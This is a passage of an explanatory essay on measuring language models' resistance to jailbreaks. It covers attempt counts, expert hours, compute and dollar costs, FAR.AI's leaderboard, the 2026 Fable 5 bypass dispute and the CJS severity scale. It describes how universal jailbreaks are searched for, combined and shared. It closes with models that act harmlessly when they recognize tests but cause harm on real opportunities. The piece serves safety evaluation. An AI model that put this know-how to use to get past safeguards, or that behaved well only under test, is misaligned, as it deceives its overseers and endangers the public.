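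The formula for repeated attempts also fails if the attempts are duplicates. If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, submitting that prompt 1,000 times amounts to one attempt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Depth, Not Breadth* that a success rate for N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different. If only the attacker's attempts repeat, the forecast is too high, which is a safe error. Repetition in the tests is more dangerous, because 1,000 results without a failure may then be no better evidence than one.

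Feedback can help an attacker far more than extra attempts. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 settings, so 40 different random attempts have a 0.4 percent chance of opening it. If each dial clicks at the right digit, an attacker can solve the dials one at a time and is certain to open the lock within 40 attempts. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt. An attacker who learns from a model's responses no longer draws from the distribution the testers sampled. A bound for N attempts would therefore have to cover the best possible search strategy, which nobody knows for a language model.

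## Attackers limited by money, time and skill

Developers start from the attacker's resources because nobody can bound the best possible search strategy. They decide what kind of person the safeguards must stop, find testers with at least that person's skill, and measure how much time or money the testers need to get past the safeguards.

### The attackers in a safety framework

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the attackers these safeguards are meant to stop as individuals or groups "with basic STEM backgrounds" who want to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic assumes that these people cannot manage alone and need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. They would therefore need a universal jailbreak,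 one that works across many questions, and it would have to leave the model's answers detailed and correct.

Anthropic commits to putting "significant obstacles" in these attackers' way on the most likely paths to harm. It rejects the stricter reading that the safeguards must be 100 percent effective, and sets no numerical target because it considers the risk impossible to quantify for now.

The definition leaves out several kinds of attacker. Anthropic provisionally excludes anyone who needs only brief help, although it concedes that a novice might quickly get a complete plan and carry it out without the model. It also offers less protection against weapons its filters don't target. It considers some other routes unlikely, such as finding a universal jailbreak and keeping it secret, buying one on the black market, or abusing the exemptions it grants to vetted customers.

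A separate ASL-3 standard covers theft of the model itself. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the level as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". The same month, Anthropic amended its policy so that the theft standard excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working under pressure from a state.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that attackers need months of help. Anthropic expected a publicly known and highly effective universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Over a two-month project, that still allows 6 to 12 days of access, and an attacker can ask dozens of questions in less than a day. The days without a jailbreak hinder an attacker who needs advice whenever something goes wrong in the laboratory, but do little to stop one who can save up questions.

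People other than novices also misuse these models. The most notable cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) involved suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and commercial spyware vendors, among others. Only one of these cases involved the company's strongest models.

### Measuring expert time

Anthropic's main evidence on effort came from a public challenge to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by *classifiers*, separate models that block dangerous requests and responses. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four spent 50 hours each on average, and at least 33.

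The 50-hour figure leaves out the time of the 335 who gave up or ran out of time. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, defines the cost of a jailbreak in a way that includes failures:

cost per success = average effort per attack / share of attacks that succeed

If the other 335 people had spent ten hours each, the total would have been 3,550 hours, or almost 890 hours per success. The 50-hour figure describes someone with a talent for jailbreaking, and a group that recruited people without knowing who had that talent would spend closer to 890 hours per success.

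The challenge may overstate or understate the difficulty for a real attacker. A grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, and they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question. A novice with no grader might not notice that an answer was wrong. But the classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to block fewer honest requests, so they may have been easier to get past.

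Government testers have measured how long experts need to jailbreak several companies' models. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the first system, because a publicly known weakness still worked. On the second, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

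This comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems, and that the same model could be far easier to jailbreak on other subjects. More capable models were not noticeably safer. Capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

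The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. Its results cover models released up to October 2025.

In 2025 Anthropic also offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its classifiers, or up to $520 an hour for an expert who needs 50 hours. The payment gives people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them, unless someone else offers more. Anthropic therefore planned to watch black markets for signs that buyers were outbidding it.

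### Measuring computation

Hours of expert work are hard to compare between testers and are a poor measure of automated attacks. Cryptographers measure a system's strength by its *work factor*, the amount of computation needed to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models.

They let an attack make up to λ attempts at each harmful request, stopping at the first success. For each λ they calculate two quantities:

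- R(λ) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ attempts.
- C(λ) is the average computation per request, including the target model, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

Plotting R against C as λ grows gives a *risk–compute curve*. The computation at which R reaches 50 percent summarizes the curve. This value is recorded as infinite if R never reaches 50 percent within the permitted attempts.

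They ran three attacks on ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One was the gradient-based attack GCG, which needs access to the model's weights, and another applied ready-made templates to the request. The table shows their results for three sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, with computation in trillions of operations:

| Model size | GCG: computation to reach 50% | GCG: success within 10 attempts | Templates: computation to reach 50% | Templates: success within 10 attempts |
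|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

GCG is 20 times as expensive against the largest model as against the smallest, but templates are less than three times as expensive. Part of the increase for templates comes from the cost of running a larger model. An attacker who can choose will use templates, so the extra cost of GCG does not protect anyone.

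Safety training can also help against one attack and hurt against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a four-billion-parameter model to a version with extra safety training. The extra training slightly increased the computation needed for the template attack, from 21 to 25 trillion operations. But GCG, which never reached 50 percent on the original model, reached it on the safer version after 189 trillion operations. They suspect that the training used only natural-language attacks, which look nothing like the strings that GCG produces. Breaking the safety-trained model took about five times as much computation in the best-protected subject category as in the worst-protected one.

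All these attacks take so little computing power that it would hardly limit an attacker on models this small. A complete GCG run on 200 requests took three to ten hours on a single graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. The study did not include the largest commercial models or attacks designed around a particular defence, and counting operations leaves out the human work of devising an attack.

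### Measuring money

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the dollar cost of attacks on commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

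The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they used three stages:

1. Try each combination on eight requests per area, and keep it for an area if it works on at least half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, again keeping those that work on at least half.
3. Try the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. A combination that works on at least 75 percent of them counts as a universal jailbreak for that area.

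| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The counts include any combination that was universal in at least one area. The average spending is the total cost of the search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. That understates the cost to an attacker who needs only one, because many of the successes were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend before finding the first:

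cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds

They count near-duplicates as less than one success each, and they assume an attacker who gives each candidate a quick trial and then tests the promising ones about 100 times. The results by area are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
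| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

These figures depend heavily on how the attacker spends the money. Without the quick trial, the estimated cost of a cyber jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $581 to $6,200, although the model and the available jailbreaks are the same. The figures are all for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI explains that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

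FAR.AI also points out that an attacker can move on to another model after a refusal. If several models can do the job, the attacker can choose the one that is cheapest to break. Strong safeguards on Claude Fable 5 do little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from Gemini 3.1 Pro for a few hundred dollars. They matter most for tasks that only the best-protected models can do.

### What a failed search proves

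The entry is "over $14,200" wherever the search found nothing, both for Grok 4.5 on biology and for Claude Fable 5 on everything, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of the model.

The calculation uses an upper bound of about 3/m on the success rate after m tests without a success. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than about 0.3 percent of all combinations are. An attacker who draws from the same pool would then need to try more than 330 candidates on average to find a universal one. Timm and colleagues convert this number into dollars.

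Even for that attacker, $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost, and a single search could cost less. If the true share is 0.3 percent, the attacker has a 26 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak among the first 100 candidates, at less than a third of the average cost.

The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the automated judges miss many successful attacks. In a check against 600 responses labelled by people, they wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of successful ones (33 percent in biology). If they missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, one that worked on all 72 biology requests would appear to work on only 67 percent, below the 75 percent needed to pass. The misses cannot be spread that evenly, because ten of the expert combinations passed the biology test on an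 older model, Grok 4.3.

The most important limit is the choice of method. Testers who break a model show that doing so takes no more time or money than they spent, but testers who fail learn only that their own method requires more, and an untried method may require less. The seven hours in the UK institute's test are therefore an upper limit on the time an expert needs to break that system, while the $14,200 is a lower limit on the cost of one way of searching.

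An attacker's skill can make a large difference. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost half of the combinations the expert chose were universal, compared with about one in 56 of the random ones. The expert used the same techniques as the random search and did not tailor the combinations to any one model.

FAR.AI also left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the model's answers, because running such methods on this scale would have cost too much. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of attack on Anthropic's models, using 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to misinformation. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the response was harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

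| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Search that adapts to the model's responses | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

On Claude Fable 5, the adaptive search succeeded more than 100 times as often as the fixed attacks. An AI model ran the search without human help, and most successes came within the first two rounds of changes.

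These results do not contradict FAR.AI's. Franco counted successes on single requests and did not look for universal jailbreaks, and most of the requests were about subjects other than weapons and hacking. The adaptive search succeeded on only 0.6 percent of cybersecurity requests with Fable 5 and 1.1 percent with Fable 5.1. But the results do show that a model's resistance to fixed attacks is weak evidence of its resistance to adaptive ones.

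Results for one version of a model may not carry over to the next either. Fable 5.1 is newer than Fable 5 but did worse against both attacks that Franco ran on it. Part of the difference may be because Franco changed the attacking model between the two tests, and part because Fable 5 often did not respond at all. Fable 5 answered 56 percent of the prompts in these two attacks, compared with 76 percent for Fable 5.1.

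### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government came into conflict over which attackers a developer must stop. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

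According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at the launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on June 12, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Fears of unauthorized Chinese access also reportedly contributed to the government's decision (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led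 the White House to shut down*).

That evening Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. It objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass, and that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. *Wired* reported that the White House had demanded that all jailbreaks be blocked.

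Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of the exploit.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1. By then the government had also turned its attention to OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, an issue of its AI Safety Newsletter, describes a decision to restrict access to GPT-5.6.

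### Any bypass, or only a dangerous one

A defense that must block all jailbreaks needs a worst-case guarantee. A single bypass would break that guarantee, even if it gave the attacker almost nothing.

There is a serious argument for treating any bypass as a warning. The safeguards on Fable 5 were the main barrier between the public and the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. A bypass proves that the safeguards can fail, and a few harmless examples don't show how much else could get through. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models concerned the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If those were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, even if the same prompts could have made Fable 5 do something harder.

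Anthropic argues that a useful standard has to consider what the attacker gains. It divides jailbreaks into minor ones that unlock only requests that were probably harmless, narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones. It aims to keep the first two kinds from doing much damage and to make universal ones very expensive. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop successful attacks. The adversary in this standard has limited time and money and wants help that other tools cannot give.

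Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and sided with Anthropic on the facts. In the Axios article *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says the researchers asked questions that people defending their own systems would normally ask. She considered the government's reaction far out of proportion to the findings.

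The strict standard makes work harder for these defenders. Finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it, so a classifier can stop every attacker only by blocking many honest users. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The new classifier blocks even more of them during ordinary programming.

It doesn't meet the strict standard either, because a technique that still gets through almost 1 percent of the time may succeed after enough attempts. Anthropic expects the responses that get through to contain too little detail to help an attacker, but this argument again concerns what the attacker gains. By lifting the controls, the government in effect accepted a model that someone can still jailbreak.

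A weakness of Anthropic's standard is that the company applies it to its own product. To judge whether a bypass is narrow, testers must search for broader uses of it, and a search that finds none only covers the methods they tried. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

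### Grading jailbreaks by severity

After the dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The company is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that companies and governments can agree on how serious a newly found jailbreak is. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

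The level depends on four scores:

- *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score is for output that matches the work of experts or greatly speeds them up.
- *Breadth* measures how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
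- *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work can score zero.

Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets. The other two scores describe the time and skill the attacker needs, much like the measurements of expert hours and search costs.

Adding the four scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no quick repair is possible.

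A score of zero for capability gain makes the finding CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, since every scanner detects the flaw.

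If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the bypass that led to the export controls would also be CJS-0. Someone who believes the same prompts could have produced more would give it a higher score for capability gain. The scale narrows this dispute without settling it. Testers can investigate what remains by trying the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models cannot find.

The score also depends on other companies' safeguards. If a rival model that attackers can jailbreak for a few hundred dollars counts as an available tool, a jailbreak of a better-protected model adds less to what they can already do and gets a lower score. A developer could then report its jailbreaks as less severe without having improved its own safeguards.

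## Do real attackers meet the assumptions?

A limit such as σ = 0.001 or $14,200 protects a system only if real attackers stay within it. A developer who relies on a limit of this kind has to defend most of the following premises:

1. Attack inputs stay close to a distribution that the developer can sample.
2. Attackers do not adapt to the defence.
3. Each attacker has to overcome the limit alone.
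4. The limit stays where the developer measured it.
5. The adversary is a person outside the system.

Few guarantees need all five assumptions. The bound ε/σ for a fixed system holds against an adaptive attacker who stays within the density cap, and a certificate for small changes to an image holds no matter how many people share an attack. Forecasts from sampled queries and estimates of how much work a search takes need most of the five.

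### Can testers sample the attacks?

A cap on edits keeps attacks close to known data by making the attacker start from an honest input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on such defences mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

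- a change to a given input that nobody can notice
- any change to a given input that preserves its content
- any input that looks genuine to a person
- any input with some required content, such as malware that must still work
- anything at all

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for example, has to keep the fight watchable. But the viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. These changes alter almost every pixel, so they fall far outside the radii that randomized smoothing can certify. A person writing a jailbreak has even more freedom, because the prompt only has to convey what help the person wants.

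The toy game has some value as a minimum requirement, because a classifier that fails after invisible changes will not withstand visible ones. It also has precise rules. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued that research on language models has lost this precision. Researchers now usually let the attacker write any prompt, and they count an attack as successful if the output is harmful, which is partly a matter of opinion. A prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful text might then count as a success, although it reveals no new weakness. Rando and colleagues warn that even small changes to images remain a largely unsolved problem after a decade, and that another decade may bring little progress on the vaguer problems with language models. They also report an opposing view, that the problems became messier because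 researchers began studying real threats.

Data on real attackers are scarce. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents three case studies meant to narrow the gap between research and practice. One uses data from a security company that detects phishing websites with deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data.

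People who write such pages are not σ-smooth for any σ relative to a base distribution of training pages. The sample probably exaggerates how common these pages are, because a detector tends to be uncertain about unusual pages. But the company most needs a guarantee for these pages.

Gilmer and colleagues give the best counterargument. If attackers choose a method before the defender builds a model, that method defines a distribution that the defender can sample and train on. The phishing-detection company can do this with last month's pages. But once attackers design their inputs around the finished model, there is no fixed distribution to sample.

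Developers can try to anticipate attacks by simulating attackers. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, had three leading language models attack others in 21 scenarios. The attacks had little in common with those in existing benchmarks. Their cosine similarity was only 0.02 to 0.14, on a measure where unrelated texts score near 0 and texts that match on the chosen measure score 1. Together, the three attackers found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. A developer who tested with only that one could have missed up to 58 percent of these attacks, and a fourth attacker might have found more.

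### Do attackers adapt?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences by tailoring their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

A single test can miss many successful attacks, as the benchmark of Jain and colleagues shows. The attacking model reads the defender's earlier responses and changes its approach over as many as 15 rounds, while the defender treats every round as a new conversation. Only 0 to 1 percent of attacks succeeded with the opening message, compared with 8.3 to 19.0 percent over 15 rounds.

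Part of this increase may come from repetition. If every round had an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 rounds would succeed 14 percent of the time, even without adaptation. Repetition would help less if the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, as they seem to have been. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates, 8.3 and 11.1 percent, yet in one scenario the attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and 7 percent of the time against GPT-5.4. Both figures come from few trials, but their 95 percent confidence intervals, 36 to 80 percent and 1 to 30 percent, do not overlap. The overall rates do not show weak spots like this one, but an attacker who can try several approaches will settle on them.

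The usual reply is that few real attackers go to so much trouble. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or *gradients*, the calculations that show which small change to an input would most increase a model's error. Among the phishing pages that resembled the training data, they found evasion techniques known for decades. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors. An intruder normally cannot access the detector's gradients or query it, so the most practical attack is a change that requires no knowledge of the model.

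Some well-known attacks may also make the danger seem greater than it is. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicized "real-world" cases, mostly from a list kept by the research organization MITRE. In some, the attackers were academics with no malicious purpose, and in others the attack would not have achieved anything a real attacker would plausibly want.

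Researchers also rarely report how much money or effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

However, the lack of recorded gradient attacks is only weak evidence that attackers do not adapt. Victims cannot report an evasion they never noticed, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. More importantly, an attacker can adapt without gradients, using a tactic as simple as editing a page until it gets through. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, and both relied only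 on their knowledge of phishing.

Defenders can make this harder by withholding feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The outer layers block large-scale probing, and the final decision combines the layers and comes with a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change made a difference. A chatbot, however, has to show its answer to the user, and a refusal often makes clear what triggered it.

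Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence is worth having even if it stops only attackers with little knowledge, because such attackers are the most common. This is convincing for spam, where the harm grows with the number of messages that get through, but less so where a single success could cause a disaster. The suspected state-sponsored groups and the spyware vendors in Anthropic's threat report have the resources to adapt. They may be rare, but a developer still has to plan for them when the potential harm is most severe.

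### Do attackers work alone?

Limits on attempts, time and money usually apply to one attacker, but attackers can share a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares to a reusable key. If 1,000 people split the $14,200 cost of finding one, each pays $14.20.

Sharing discoveries also defeats a limit on attempts per attacker. Suppose each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and a service allows each of 1,000 attackers 100 attempts. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, about one succeeds on average. If they share, the group has a 63 percent chance of finding a jailbreak, and if it finds one, all 1,000 can use it. The expected number of successful attackers rises from one to about 630, although nobody has exceeded the limit.

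Much of this sharing has already happened. FAR.AI took some components of its successful jailbreaks from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes. A jailbreak can also work on later models. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked without changes on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so attackers had no need to find a new one on the day of release. Attackers with little skill succeeded against the new model 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested, including weapons and cyberattacks.

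Developers can respond by fixing the weakness and banning the accounts that exploit it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belonged to a known class that other developers already defend against.

Sharing a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to discover and fix it. Suppose each use has a one in 1,000 chance of alerting the developer. One person who uses it 50 times has a 95 percent chance of escaping notice. If 1,000 people each use it 50 times, the developer is practically certain to notice, and the first alert comes after about 1,000 uses on average. A public jailbreak may therefore be easier to obtain than a private one but stop working sooner.

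Repairs do little against an attacker who saves up questions, and they depend on someone reporting the jailbreak or the developer detecting the misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find jailbreaks lack a safe and reliable way to report them. A ban may cost the attacker no more than the price of a new account. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't repair downloaded copies or ban their users.

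### Does the limit stay where it was?

A limit on expert time assumes that experts are scarce, but AI agents now do attack research themselves.

The clearest measurements of the change come from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was then under consideration as a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. An unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on organizing the work.

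The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For a small version of the scheme, the expected work to recover the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The $100,000 was spent on finding the attack, so anyone who reads the paper can now use it without paying that again.

HAWK was not an isolated case. According to The Hacker News (2026), five AI models broke 65 to 86 percent of the easier schemes in a set of 191 codebreaking tasks, and 6 to 12 of the full-strength ones. Checking a claimed attack can take longer than finding it. Anthropic's model needed about a week to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. But an attacker with enough computing power to run an attack can skip this check, because recovering the key shows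 that the attack works.

Mathematical assumptions about hardness have failed too. The *3SUM* problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The *all-pairs shortest paths* problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard methods take about n² and n³ steps, and two well-known hypotheses were that no algorithm could lower these exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both with an algorithm that Claude discovered, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different method for 3SUM and refuted the corresponding hypothesis about sums of k numbers for every odd k.

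These improvements are tiny in practice. Ignoring constants, the new exponent saves about 1 percent of the steps for a list of a million numbers, and halving the work would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The learning guarantees based on signatures and pseudorandom generators also do not use these hypotheses. But the results weaken the argument that a problem must be hard because experts have failed to solve it for decades. Many researchers had come to regard a related problem, about triangles in sparse networks, as "one of the most reliably hard problems in fine-grained complexity", the field that studies such exponents.

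One can reply that when some assumptions fail, others still hold. The attack on HAWK does not affect the other candidate standards. It still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the original security, although HAWK would then lose many of its practical advantages. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list two other famous problems that their algorithm does not speed up, one of which is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables.

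The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), even considers the timing ideal, because the world is just now replacing its older public-key methods and AI can expose weak candidates before anyone depends on them. He makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems, or if we live in "Minicrypt", Impagliazzo's hypothetical world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. The signature-based classifiers of Garg and colleagues could still work in Minicrypt, since digital signatures need only one-way functions.

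This reply has two weaknesses. One is that several assumptions can fail at once. Researchers had already shown how to convert both 3SUM and shortest paths into the triangle problem, so one algorithm refuted both hypotheses and several others. A developer who wants a fallback needs an assumption that isn't connected in this way to the one that failed.

The reply also applies only to guarantees that rest on cryptography, where a defender can often choose a longer key. If better tools cut the time an expert needs to break a developer's safeguards from seven hours to one, the developer has no key to lengthen. In constructions based on evasive sets, a moderate increase in the attacker's computing power can remove the guarantee altogether. Developers can measure a limit again whenever attackers' tools improve, but each result is valid only until the next improvement.

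### What if the model is the adversary?

All these limits concern a person who sends inputs to the system. The danger may instead come from the trained model, if it behaves well on every input testers can produce but badly on some rare input they cannot.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to train an adversary to search for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, and then correct the model on those inputs. This works only for failures that the adversary can trigger. For example, a model might behave unacceptably when it sees the solution to a mathematical puzzle that nobody has solved yet. Even testers who understood the model perfectly could not write that input, because solving the puzzle is too hard computationally, but the solution might appear later, when the model is in use.

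The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers the more general case of a model that acts harmlessly whenever it recognizes a test and causes harm when it sees a real opportunity. The center does not estimate how likely training is to produce such a model. If training did produce one, the smoothness bound would provide little assurance of safety.

Suppose a feature appears in one in a million test inputs and in 1 percent of real ones. Users are then at best 0.0001-smooth relative to the tests, even if none of them is an attacker. A model that fails exactly when the feature is present has a 37 percent chance of passing a million tests. In use, it fails on 1 percent of inputs, the maximum under the bound ε/σ. Nobody has to search for these failures, because the feature that triggers them is much more common in real inputs than in tests.

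Researchers can look for such failures by estimating their probability, without finding an input that causes one. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if 20 internal measurements are all very large. If each is very large on 1 percent of inputs and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

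The method becomes unreliable when the parts are not independent. Suppose a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no function twice, in different layers, and outputs 1 if the answers agree. The network always outputs 1, but an estimate that treats the answers as independent coin tosses gives that output a probability of 50 percent. In the center's experiments, its methods had not done better than importance sampling.

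The center argues that rough estimates may be enough. A catastrophic action is usually too complicated to happen by accident, so a model that sometimes causes harm deliberately should cause it far more often than a harmless model does by accident. Even a model that is very good at recognizing tests should occasionally mistake one for a real opportunity, which would raise its estimated risk.

However, this works only if the testers' distribution gives the dangerous input some probability. If a model fails only in response to a future event that the testers do not know about, its probability of failure under their distribution may be zero, and even a perfectly accurate estimate would be zero. The center's "main hope" is to start from an estimate for a random network and update it with all the information used to train the model, so that the estimate reflects whatever the model has learned about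 the inputs it will meet.
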